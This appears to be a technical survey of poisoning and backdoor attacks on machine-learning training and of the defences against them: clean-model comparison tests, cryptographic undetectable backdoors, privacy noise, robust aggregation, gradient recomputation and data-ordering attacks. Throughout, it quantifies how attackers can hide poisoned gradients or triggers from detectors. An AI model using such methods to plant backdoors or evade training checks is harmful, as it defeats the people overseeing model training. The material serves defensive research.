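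*Winter Soldier* (2025) extended the approach to language models. According to Souly and colleagues, it uses gradients to optimise training text so that a model learns a response to a secret prompt that never appears in the text. A defender therefore could not find the trigger by searching the data.

### The trace of an effective attack

Even so, a successful attack must make the model treat some input differently from how a clean model would. Esfandiari and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. The defender needs a labelled dataset known to be clean, a suspect dataset, and an input to examine. For each possible label, the defender calculates the share of a dataset's examples that fit at least as badly as the input would with that label. Labels with a share above a threshold ε count as plausible. The defender does this once with a model trained on the clean data and once with a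 model trained on the suspect data, and raises an alarm if no label is plausible in both cases.

For example, the test would flag a truck with a coloured patch if its plausible labels were "truck" and "car" under the clean model but only "bird" under the suspect one.

Esfandiari and colleagues define an attack as effective on an input if the clean model rules out the attacker's label and the suspect model rules out every other label. The two models' sets of plausible labels then cannot overlap, so detection follows from the definition, however much computing power the attacker has. An attack that changes the model's answer less decisively can escape detection.

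If both datasets are clean, each model wrongly rules out the true label with probability at most ε, so the false-alarm rate is at most 2ε, or 10 percent at ε = 0.05. The paper gives a slightly lower limit of 9.75 percent, but its proof requires the two datasets to be independent, which is impossible when they share the examined input, unless that input is fixed in advance. The 2ε limit does not require independence.

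Esfandiari and colleagues added a small patch to randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images in each pass through the data. They then examined 500 patched and 500 clean images that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the results at ε = 0.05.

| Share of training images patched | Attack success | Patched images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
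| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

At the lowest rate, an average of one image was patched in each pass through the 50,000, yet the attack succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. The test became more sensitive as the attack became more effective, which a test on the average gradient cannot guarantee. Poison did not cause all of the alarms, since the test flagged 9.8 percent of the patched images even when the training data contained no poison.

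The test also detected the Witches' Brew attack, missing 9 percent of cases with 3 percent false alarms at ε = 0.15. To catch that attack, the defender has to examine the target image. In the luggage scenario, this means running the test on every bag that arrives, using a clean model for comparison. How much clean data the comparison model needs is still unknown.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

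Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their attacker is the party that trains the model, such as a company hired to do so. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, but anyone can check them. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model outputs the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

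A defender who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference. If one string in 2¹²⁸ is valid, a billion random guesses have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding it. The backdoor's concealment depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the defender having limited computing power, since a defender with unlimited power could try every string.

The second construction applies to models that learn from randomly generated features of the input. Its backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who has the architecture, weights and training data.

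| Method | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Can the defender detect the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a clean model | Training data | Trusted labelled data and an input that activates the attack | Yes, if the attack is decisive on that input |
| Signature backdoor | The training process | Answers to queries | Not efficiently |
| Random-feature backdoor | The randomness used in training | Architecture, weights and training data | Not efficiently |

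The results are compatible because the comparison test starts with an input that activates the backdoor, while the cryptographic constructions make such an input infeasible to find. If the attacker used a signed input on a deployed model, a defender comparing its output with a clean model's at that moment could still notice the difference. The constructions do not show that someone who can only plant documents on the web could create such a backdoor.

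The random-feature construction is the more troubling of the two for gradient tests because the attacker can follow the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data. The defender then has no poisoned examples or false gradients to find. Only the random numbers differ from honest training, and a defender can block this attack by generating them independently of the party that trains the model.

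## Privacy noise and differences between honest participants

A poisoned gradient can stay hidden even when every batch is large, because participants may add noise to their gradients to protect their data, and honest participants' data may differ persistently. A longer test can overcome the added noise but not the differences in data.

### Clipping and added noise

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one record. In training, a worker first clips its gradients by shortening any single-example gradient longer than a chosen length C to length C. It then averages the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. Because of the clipping, replacing one example in a batch of b changes the average by at most 2C/b, and the worker can use this bound to calculate how much noise will hide any single example.

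The strength of the guarantee depends on a parameter ε. Changing one record may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability. Guerraoui and colleagues use a standard formula for the noise in each coordinate:

privacy noise = (2C/bε) × √(2 ln(1.25/failure probability))

With batches of 50, an ε of 0.2 per step and a failure probability of one in a million, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.06C, slightly more than C, the largest gradient norm that clipping allows.

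Suppose the privacy noise is three times the sampling noise σ. Independent variances add, so the total noise is √(1 + 9)σ, or about 3.2σ. For a fixed shift, r falls by the same factor and detection takes ten times as many steps. If r is 0.1 without privacy noise, adding the noise means that a test along a known direction takes 21,650 steps instead of 2,165, and a test on the total squared deviation in a model with a million parameters takes 6.6 million instead of 658,000. A malicious worker that chooses its own vectors can instead make its shift about 3.2 times as large at the same risk of detection.

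Increasing the batch size b reduces privacy noise faster than sampling noise, because privacy noise is proportional to 1/b and sampling noise to 1/√b. In the example, a batch four times as large lowers privacy noise from 3σ to 0.75σ and sampling noise from σ to 0.5σ, which reduces the number of steps the test needs from 21,650 to about 1,760.

The effect of privacy noise on detection also depends on who adds it. If a trusted server receives the raw gradients and adds noise only before it publishes the model, it can test the gradients first, so the noise does not weaken the tests. Guerraoui and colleagues study workers that do not trust the server with their data. These workers add the noise themselves, so the server receives only noisy gradients.

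Privacy noise has one advantage for the defender, who knows its distribution exactly. The noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction and independent between steps. When it makes up nine tenths of the variance, a 10 percent error in the estimated sampling variance causes only a 1 percent error in the total. Clipping also rules out tails heavy enough to make the variance infinite. But clipping can change the mean gradient, so the defender has to clip the reference gradients in the same way.

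### A privacy guarantee is a limit on tests

*Gaussian Differential Privacy*, by Dong, Roth and Su, defines privacy in terms of hypothesis tests. Training satisfies the definition at level μ if telling apart the outputs of training on two datasets that differ in one record is at least as hard as telling apart two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. For anyone who sees only the private output, the detectability index D of one changed record is therefore at most μ. At μ = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, no test can detect the change more than about 9 percent of the time.

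For k changed records, the limit rises to kμ. At μ = 1, an attacker must therefore change at least five records before any test on the output could reach D = 4.65. With 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted backdoors in language models, the limit is 250, which is far too high to rule out detection. The guarantee can make a few poisoned records undetectable, but it does not by itself prevent detection of an attack that large.

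A privacy guarantee stated with ε implies a similar limit on the evidence. According to *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022), if the guarantee's failure probability is zero, changing one record yields a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or average log likelihood ratio, of at most ε or ε², whichever is smaller. At ε = 0.1 per step, the limit is 0.01 per step. A test with 1 percent false alarms and 99 percent power needs an average log likelihood ratio of at least 4.5, so it would take at least 450 steps even if the altered record were in every batch.

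### The largest bias that noise can hide

An attacker who knows the noise distribution can calculate how to exploit it. In *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy*, Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who intercepts a published number, or controls a sensor, and replaces the private value with a false one. The attacker wants the false values to have the highest possible mean while keeping their divergence from the honest distribution no higher than a limit γ. The best attack multiplies the honest probability of each value y by e^(y/κ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The attacker chooses the constant κ so that the divergence equals γ.

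For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the most efficient attack shifts the mean by √(2γ)σ and leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. For Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, the best attack also changes the shape and can hide a larger bias. At γ = 2, the bias is about 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 2 for Gaussian noise, but at γ = 0.1 the two are almost equal. Halving ε doubles the Laplace noise and therefore doubles the hidden bias.

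Giraldo and colleagues also derive the best response to this attack, a likelihood-ratio test. Its log likelihood ratio is y/κ minus a constant, so the average evidence depends only on the mean of the false values. An attacker who changes the distribution's shape but not its bias produces the same average evidence, and no alternative achieves a larger bias within the same limit.

The same reasoning applies to a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear either way. To keep the test undecided for T steps on average, the attacker must reduce γ in proportion to 1/T. With error rates of 1 percent and T = 1,000, γ is 0.0045 and the largest Gaussian shift is about 0.095σ. At T = 4,000, the largest shift is half as big, because it falls in proportion to 1/√T. This is the usual square-root law, except that σ now includes the privacy noise.

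Ünsal and Önen (2021), in *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms*, give the alarm threshold for a single published sum. The noise depends on the sum's sensitivity, the most that one record can change it. If the defender does not know the sign of the attack, the alarm should go off when the published value differs from the true one by more than

(sensitivity/ε) × ln(1/false-alarm rate)

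With ε = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 9.2 times the sensitivity. An attack as large as the sensitivity triggers the alarm only 1.1 percent of the time, and an attack must be 17 times the sensitivity for the test to detect it with 99 percent probability. The Laplace paper's computed curves also show that the test is close to guessing at ε = 0.015, and *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (2022) reports the same pattern for Gaussian noise. The Laplace paper also gives an interval of biases that the defender will detect, but this interval cannot be right because it includes zero and excludes very large biases. The threshold does not depend on that result.

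### Robust aggregation under privacy noise

The norm of the privacy noise grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters, while clipping limits the gradient's norm to C. The variance-to-norm ratio therefore grows with model size, so the guarantees of many robust aggregation rules may no longer hold.

Guerraoui and colleagues analyzed minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which has the loosest limit on that ratio of the rules they considered. To keep the guarantee, either the batch size must grow with √d or the tolerated share of malicious workers must shrink as √d grows. For ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, they conclude that each worker needs batches of more than 5,000 images. That figure leaves out the constants in their formula. With the constants included, each worker needs batches of at least 84,000 images if 10 percent of workers are malicious, ε = 0.2 per step and the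 failure probability is one in a million.

They tested the combination on a model with only 69 parameters that recognises phishing websites. Five of 11 workers were malicious, and the server used MDA.

| Batch size per worker | Privacy noise alone | Attack alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training suffered significantly | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |
| 50 | Little effect | Little effect | MDA protected noticeably less well |
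| 500 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that training with batches of 10 could not tolerate the noise alone or the attack alone. The losses grew gradually as the noise increased.

For strongly convex losses, they also show that the error remaining after T steps can be proportional to d/(T b² ε²), whereas without privacy noise it does not depend on d. Their proof uses a rule that outputs a single honest worker's gradient. The result therefore holds for some resilient rules but may not hold for all of them, since averaging many honest gradients would cancel much of the noise.

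In a follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that no rule can satisfy the variance-to-norm condition everywhere once workers add privacy noise, because the true gradient shrinks to zero near a minimum but the noise does not. They therefore required the condition only where the gradient is longer than some value η, which guarantees that training reaches a gradient no longer than about η. Larger batches lower η.

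The experiments included 2,295 training runs on small image datasets, with 15 workers training a network of 79,510 parameters. On Fashion-MNIST, the model reached 84 to 85 percent accuracy without privacy noise or an attack, and close to 80 percent with privacy noise alone for most batch sizes. When six workers used the "A Little Is Enough" attack and ε was 0.05 per step, accuracy stayed well below 60 percent even with batches of 1,500. With three malicious workers and ε = 0.2, larger batches improved accuracy significantly. In the harder settings where training still worked, each worker needed batches of at least 1,000, instead of about 50, to match the accuracy of private training without an attack. Accuracy was often reasonable even where the relaxed condition failed, so the condition is stricter than these attacks require.

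*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) replaces this condition with a more general definition of resilience and proves that every algorithm must trade off privacy, resilience and accuracy. Earlier results exaggerate this trade-off because they rely on a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for resilience. The paper also proposes a rule that selects workers whose vectors have a covariance matrix with a small largest eigenvalue.

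### Privacy as protection

The privacy guarantee that hides a few poisoned records also limits their effect. If nobody can tell from the model whether someone changed a record, the change cannot have altered the model's behaviour much.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound. They describe the attacker as trying to minimize a quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. Changing one record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so changing k records can do so by at most a factor of e^(kε). If the quantity is never negative, changing k records therefore cannot reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times the original. At ε = 0.1 for the whole training run, halving the expected value takes at least seven records. The bound is weaker if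 the privacy guarantee includes a failure probability, because the attacker might then be able to reduce the quantity to zero.

The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned documents grows. To stop 250 poisoned documents from raising the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of 2.7, ε would have to be at most 0.004 for the entire run.

In experiments with private regression models, Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked better when they altered more records or when ε was larger. Altering 10 of 317 training points at ε = 0.1 did not significantly reduce the loss the attacker was trying to minimize, although the bound allowed a reduction of 63 percent. Altering 100 of 1,598 wine records at ε = 1 made a model rate a poor wine much more highly. The attacks they tested achieved less than the bound permits, either because the bound is loose or because better attacks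 exist.

Clipping may protect a model even when the formal guarantee is too weak to matter. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the gradients of poisoned and clean images and found that poisoned gradients were longer and usually pointed in a different direction. The difference in length was greater when they retrained a finished model, because the clean gradients had already shrunk. Clipping removes the advantage of greater length, so a poisoned gradient ten times as long as the clipping threshold C has a tenth of the influence it would otherwise have.

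Hong and colleagues then trained models with clipping and noise, including at settings that gave no meaningful privacy. This halved the accuracy lost to randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned image. Attacks with several poisoned images could still succeed but needed more of them than they did against ordinary training. The method did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy, though the team considers that attack unrealistic. The bound of Ma and colleagues cannot explain the benefit, which appeared even when ε was too large to give meaningful privacy. Clipping is the more likely cause, but it would not reduce the influence of poisoned examples whose gradients are no larger than those of clean examples.

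Whether privacy helps or harms the defender therefore depends on the attacker. Clipping and the bound both limit an attacker who can alter a few records. They don't limit a malicious worker, because the privacy guarantee covers the records of honest workers and not the vectors a malicious worker sends. The server can clip each worker's whole vector, but the honest workers' noise still makes malicious vectors harder to detect.

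### Differences that do not average away

Honest workers with different data have different mean gradients. A hospital that treats mostly children, for example, will keep pushing a diagnostic model in a direction that other hospitals do not. Let ζ be the standard deviation of these honest offsets along the tested direction. If the offsets are Gaussian and stay constant, the average of one worker's gradients over T steps varies with a standard deviation of √(ζ² + σ²/T), so a worker that adds a push δ to its honest gradient has

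D = δ ÷ √(ζ² + σ²/T)

Only the second term shrinks as the test continues, so D can never exceed δ/ζ. The table shows the effect for the original example, with a shift of 0.1 and noise of 0.5.

| ζ | D after 100 steps | D after 2,500 steps | Limit of D | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 | None | Approaches 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2 | 16% |
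| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 31% |

When the push equals ζ, a defender who sets the two error rates equal is wrong 31 percent of the time, however long the test runs. In that case, D reaches 90 percent of its limit after about 107 steps. Privacy noise that raises the variance tenfold increases this to about 1,070 steps but doesn't change the limit.

When only sampling noise hides the attack, the hidden drift grows with √T, where T is the number of steps. Lasting differences between honest workers can hide a constant push, so on a flat loss the drift grows in proportion to T. If ten of 100 workers push by 0.1 and the step size is 0.01, they move the parameter by 1.0 in 10,000 steps. The random walk caused by honest noise has a standard deviation of only 0.05 over the same period.

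A defender can get below this floor with more information. If a worker was honest during an earlier period, the defender can measure its offset from that period and test for a change. However, a worker that pushes from the start has the push in its baseline, and honest data can change too. A defender who knows which workers might collude can pool them. Pooling ten that share a push raises the limit from δ/ζ to √10 × δ/ζ, because their honest offsets partly cancel. Trusted data similar to a worker's own would reveal its proper offset, but a server designed to protect workers' privacy rarely has such data.

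### Bucketing

Many aggregation rules discard unusual honest workers as outliers. As a remedy, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) proposes that the server shuffle the workers at random, divide them into small groups, average the vectors in each group and apply the robust rule to the averages.

When honest values are −1 or +1 with equal probability, their median is usually −1 or +1, far from the mean of 0. If the server first averages the values in random pairs, about half of the averages are 0, a quarter are −1 and a quarter are +1, so with many pairs the median of the averages is almost always 0.

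However, bucketing lets one malicious worker contaminate its whole group. With 100 workers, ten of them malicious, pairing leaves 50 averages, up to ten of which contain a malicious vector. The contaminated share can double to 20 percent, while the variance between honest averages falls by half. For an ideal rule, the net effect is worse, as the smallest possible error guarantee of the kind Boudou and colleagues use rises from 0.125ζ² to about 0.167ζ². Bucketing therefore helps rules such as the median and Krum, which discard much of the honest data, more than a rule that is already close to the best possible.

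Bucketing also doesn't help identify attackers. Averaging a pair halves the push but reduces honest variation only to ζ/√2, so the limit on D drops by a factor of √2. A server that uses bucketing for its updates should still test each worker's record separately.

### Mimicry and skewed gradients

A malicious worker can do harm even with an honest vector. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi describe in the same paper, all malicious workers copy one honest worker, so the model gives that worker's data too much weight. If ten of 100 workers copy a worker whose offset is 2ζ, the plain average moves by about 0.2ζ. A robust rule may move further, since the copies form a tight cluster that looks trustworthy. The attacker can add a little noise to each copy so that the server can't find them by searching for identical vectors.

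Karimireddy, He and Jaggi also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient length below the order of fζ², where f is the malicious fraction and ζ is measured over all parameters. This is because the server cannot tell whether a group with extreme values is malicious or an honest minority, the same problem that limits a defender at a single training step. With 10 percent malicious workers, the error can again reach 0.35 standard deviations of the honest values, here 0.35ζ, whatever rule the server uses. If the ambiguity came from sampling noise, the server could resolve it by keeping a record of each worker's behaviour, but a record doesn't help here because a worker's offset is the same at every step.

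The distribution of honest gradients may also be skewed. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025) reports that, when participants' data differ, the densest group of honest gradients can lie away from the average of all honest gradients. Its attack places malicious vectors inside that group, where defences that favour dense clusters accept them.

For example, suppose 60 honest workers report 0.9 and 30 report 1.2, so the honest average is 1.0. Ten malicious workers also report 0.9. A plain average moves only to 0.99. A rule that keeps the 90 values that agree most drops ten of the honest workers at 1.2 and returns 0.967, an error more than three times as large. Most of this error comes from dropping honest workers, and none of the malicious values is unusual.

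Greater diversity among honest workers also reduces the number of malicious workers an attacker needs. Suppose the attacker wants to move the average of 100 workers by 0.01, and each malicious worker stays 2ζ from the honest mean, a distance that is unusual but plausible for an honest worker. The attacker needs 25 malicious workers when ζ = 0.02, but only five when ζ = 0.1.

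## Recomputing gradients to remove the sampling noise

Two honest workers with similar data send different gradients mainly because they drew different batches. If the organisers of a run fix the batch, the model parameters and every random number in advance, a checker can recompute a worker's gradient and subtract it from the one the worker sent. Both gradients come from the worker's own batch, so the subtraction cancels the sampling noise and any lasting differences between participants' data. The only noise left comes from machines rounding their sums differently. If that were a millionth of the sampling noise, a push of r = 0.1 would be 100,000 times as large as the rounding noise, and one recomputed gradient would reveal it. The drawback is that each check repeats the worker's computation.

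### Full redundancy

A server can have several workers compute each gradient and take a majority vote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *DRACO* that when m workers are malicious, the server needs at least 2m + 1 copies of each gradient to recover the exact honest sum at every step. With only 2m copies, m matching false ones could tie with the m honest ones.

In the simplest version, groups of 2m + 1 workers compute the same gradients and the server keeps each group's majority answer. In another, each worker computes 2m + 1 gradients and sends one weighted combination of them, and the server uses these combinations to identify which workers sent false results. Either way, the trained model is identical to one trained without an attack. The guarantee holds for any noise and needs no record of past behaviour, so malicious workers gain nothing by taking turns attacking.

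Chen and colleagues measured the overhead for ResNet-152, a large image network, with 5 malicious workers among 45, which requires 11 copies of each gradient. The geometric median in the table is a robust rule that finds the point with the smallest total distance to the workers' vectors.

| Seconds per step | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
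| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Majority vote | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 254 |

Computing the gradients took almost 13 times as long, but the whole step took only 2.3 times as long because communication took up most of the time on this cluster. In a run limited by computation, the whole step would take close to 11 times as long. The number of copies depends on the number of malicious workers, not their share of the total. Ten malicious workers among 100 require 21 copies, so the 100 workers do less useful work than five would without the duplication.

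### Voting in small groups

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduces the amount of repeated computation by tolerating a few corrupted votes. The server randomly assigns workers to groups of r, where r here is the number of copies of each gradient. It takes a majority vote in each group and combines the results with a robust aggregation rule. When only a small share of workers is malicious, the expected number of corrupted votes falls exponentially as r grows.

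With 10 malicious workers among 1,000, for example, randomly dividing the workers into groups of five produces a group with a malicious majority only about once in 700 times. Full redundancy would need 21 copies of each gradient instead of five. Groups of five offer this protection only if the attacker does not choose which machines to compromise after learning the groups, because three machines are enough to control a group.

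The experiments used groups of three, and 5 of the 45 workers were malicious and used the "A Little Is Enough" attack. The table shows test accuracy for two image networks.

| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, rule alone | CIFAR-10, after voting | CIFAR-100, rule alone | CIFAR-100, after voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
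| Median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

Voting may not explain the whole improvement, because each vote also averaged 96 examples instead of 32, which left less noise to conceal the attack. The malicious share was 11 percent, well above the 1.25 percent that the main proof allows. At that share, about 40 percent of random groupings leave at least one of the 15 groups with a malicious majority. Rajput and colleagues keep the groups fixed for the whole run, so in those cases the aggregation rule has to withstand that group at every step.

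### Random spot checks

A defender who doesn't need to catch an attacker immediately can recompute a small random sample of gradients. If the defender recomputes a random 1 percent of a worker's steps, each poisoned step escapes detection with probability 0.99. The probability that 300 poisoned steps all escape is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, so the defender has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Reaching a 99 percent chance takes 459 poisoned steps. Neither figure depends on how much the attacker changes each gradient, as long as the change exceeds the numerical tolerance.

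The table compares recomputation with the statistical tests on one worker's gradients, for a model with a million equally noisy parameters. Each entry is the number of poisoned steps needed for a 99 percent chance of detection. The statistical tests have a 1 percent false-alarm rate, while exact recomputation never flags a correct gradient.

| r per step | Test along a known direction | Test with direction unknown | Recomputing 1% of steps |
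|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 26,300 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 2,165 | 658,000 | 459 |
| 0.01 | 216,000 | 65.8 million | 459 |

Spot checks are therefore most useful against quiet attacks, while a statistical test along a known direction detects pushes above r = 0.22 faster. Spot checks could also catch a malicious worker that plants a backdoor by swapping poisoned documents into its own batches. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough. If the worker used that many and put each in a separate step, a 1 percent check would catch it with 92 percent probability.

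An attacker can respond by poisoning fewer steps more heavily. If the defender checks a random 1 percent of steps, ten poisoned steps will all go unchecked 90 percent of the time, so the defender must also limit the harm one step can do. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) combines random checks with centred clipping, which caps how far malicious workers can move each update.

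Their system has no trusted server. All participants can access the training data, and a public random seed determines each one's batch. Before combining their gradients, participants each publish a hash of their own, a short fingerprint that changes if the gradient does. A joint random draw selects the validators and the participants they will check only after the hashes are published, so nobody can behave honestly just for the check. A validator recomputes the other participant's gradient instead of computing its own. If it reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two was wrong, which deters false accusations.

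Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image network with 16 participants, seven of which turned malicious at step 1,000 and attacked at every step. The honest participants usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With one validator per step, banning all seven should take about 37 steps on average if validators and the participants they check are drawn uniformly and malicious validators never report each other. One validator was enough for the network to recover from every attack tested except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. Gorbunov and colleagues also pretrained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers. The model recovered from the attacks they tried, but they left out "A Little Is Enough" because it was hard to run efficiently across separate machines.

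Because attackers are banned once honest validators catch them, the convergence bounds allow them to poison only a limited number of steps. To reach a sufficiently strict accuracy target, training therefore needs about as many steps as it would without an attack. The bound for worker momentum, by contrast, still includes a penalty that depends on the share of malicious workers.

An attacker could escape the ban by returning under a new name. As a partial remedy, Gorbunov and colleagues propose requiring newcomers to compute correct gradients for many consecutive steps before their work counts. An attacker's computing power then limits its influence, however many names it registers.

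### Numerical disagreement between machines

Comparing hashes works only if honest machines produce exactly the same numbers, and different hardware often does not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101. Different types of graphics processor (GPU) split long sums differently.

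In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) measured how often this matters. They trained ResNet-50, an image network, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on three types of GPU. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but runs on different types diverged steadily, even with the same data order and random seed. They then computed each layer in 64-bit precision and rounded the result to 32 bits. Only about 20 to 25 values per training step rounded differently on another GPU, at most 9 in every 100 million, but these were enough to make the models diverge over a run.

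A checker should therefore start from the worker's own parameters at each checked step, so that earlier disagreements do not accumulate. It can then accept any difference below a small tolerance, but an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to that amount. If the tolerance is a millionth of σ per coordinate and the model has a million parameters, the combined push can have a length of 0.001σ. If 20 of 100 workers send this push for 100,000 steps, the model drifts by about 0.6 standard deviations of the honest random walk. With a tolerance 100 times looser, the drift would be 63 standard deviations. Srivastava and colleagues also cite work showing that attackers can exploit numerical errors to forge records in proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme that compares saved model weights.

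Exact agreement removes this gap, and there are two ways to achieve it. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the checker copies that choice where its own result falls near a rounding boundary. This gave identical models on all three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For ResNet-50, the compressed log takes 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes through the data. A dishonest trainer could falsify the log, but this would only let it choose among models that differ in a few roundings.

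*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every machine add numbers in the same order. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters this way added around 60 percent overhead on an A100 GPU. In a run with spot checks, every worker would incur this overhead at every step, since nobody knows in advance which steps the checkers will pick. On mixed hardware, the reproducible arithmetic would therefore add far more overhead than recomputing 1 percent of the steps. Pairing each worker with a checker that has the same type of GPU could avoid most of the overhead, but it would leave fewer checkers to choose from.

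### Checking a whole training run

A client who outsources a model's training can order the same run from two providers and compare the results. If the results differ, a referee must find out who is wrong without repeating the whole run. In the protocol of Arun and colleagues, both providers publish hashes of intermediate checkpoints. The referee finds the first interval where the hashes diverge, and the providers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints until it is narrowed to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6 percent of the run. They then compare hashes for each operation within that step, and the referee recomputes only the first operation on which they disagree.

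The client receives the correct result if at least one provider is honest. Running two providers with the reproducible arithmetic takes about 3.2 times as much compute as one ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs of correct training need no second provider, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much compute as the training itself.

This protocol settles disputes over a run that one provider can carry out alone. Srivastava and colleagues, who use a similar search, leave distributed training to future work.

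### What recomputation misses

To recompute a gradient, a checker needs the worker's data. A hospital may be unable to share patient records, and Rajput and colleagues say their method does not suit federated learning because the server must own the data. If a worker adds privacy noise, the checker also needs the random numbers used to generate it. The checker could then subtract the noise and undo the privacy protection. For closed models, the checker also needs access to the weights.

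Malicious checkers can approve each other's false gradients, so checking fails if every checker colludes. If 20 percent of checkers collude with the attacker and checkers are drawn at random, the chance of catching at least one of 300 poisoned steps falls from 95 to 91 percent. If seven of 16 participants are malicious, the validator checking a malicious participant is honest only 60 percent of the time.

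Poisoned examples in the shared dataset also pass, because the worker computes their gradients correctly. An attacker can do harm even with clean data and correct gradients by choosing the order of the training examples.

### Genuine gradients in a harmful order

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who controls the software or storage that feeds data to the model. The attacker changes no images, text or labels. Without access to the model, the attacker trains a smaller substitute on the same data as it passes through, then sorts the examples by the substitute's losses.

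Order matters because each update changes the parameters at which the next gradient is computed. For one pass through the data with step size η,

final parameters = initial parameters − η × (sum of all batch gradients at the initial parameters) + η² × (a term that depends on the order) + smaller terms

If every example appears once in a pass, the gradients at fixed parameters add up to the same total in any order. A defender who computed that total would find no shift.

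The table gives test accuracy for batches of 32. The ranges cover four ways of sorting by loss. AG News is a collection of news articles.

| Manipulation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Examples moved between batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

The image results in the last row come from the first pass, when the attacker was only collecting data. Once the attack began, accuracy was close to random guessing in almost all of the remaining passes. Reordering whole batches did little when the system drew new batches for every pass, but moving examples between batches still did severe damage. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, reordering batches during only the tenth pass left accuracy 3 percent lower at the hundredth pass.

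Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images. The attacker calculates the gradient that images with a trigger would produce, then searches random batches of ordinary images for a batch whose gradient is similar. With a flag-like trigger, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91 percent of triggered images when the attacker could see the model, and to at most 68 percent otherwise. Results varied widely between target labels. A trigger of nine white lines, which altered as much of the image, reached 34 percent when the attacker could see the model and 18 percent otherwise, compared with about 10 percent in normal training. Accuracy on images without the trigger hardly changed.

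A checker who recomputes gradients from whatever batch the worker reports would approve any gradient computed correctly from that batch, even if the worker chose the batch to poison training. The checker therefore has to verify that the worker used the right batch, which requires a fixed, numbered dataset and a random seed that the worker cannot choose. Even a little freedom to choose batches is enough for an attack. A worker that draws two random batches at each step and keeps the one whose gradient lies further in a chosen direction shifts the mean gradient by 0.56σ in that direction, using only genuine gradients. A statistical test along that direction would detect the shift in fewer than 70 steps, but recomputing gradients from the reported batches would never reveal it.

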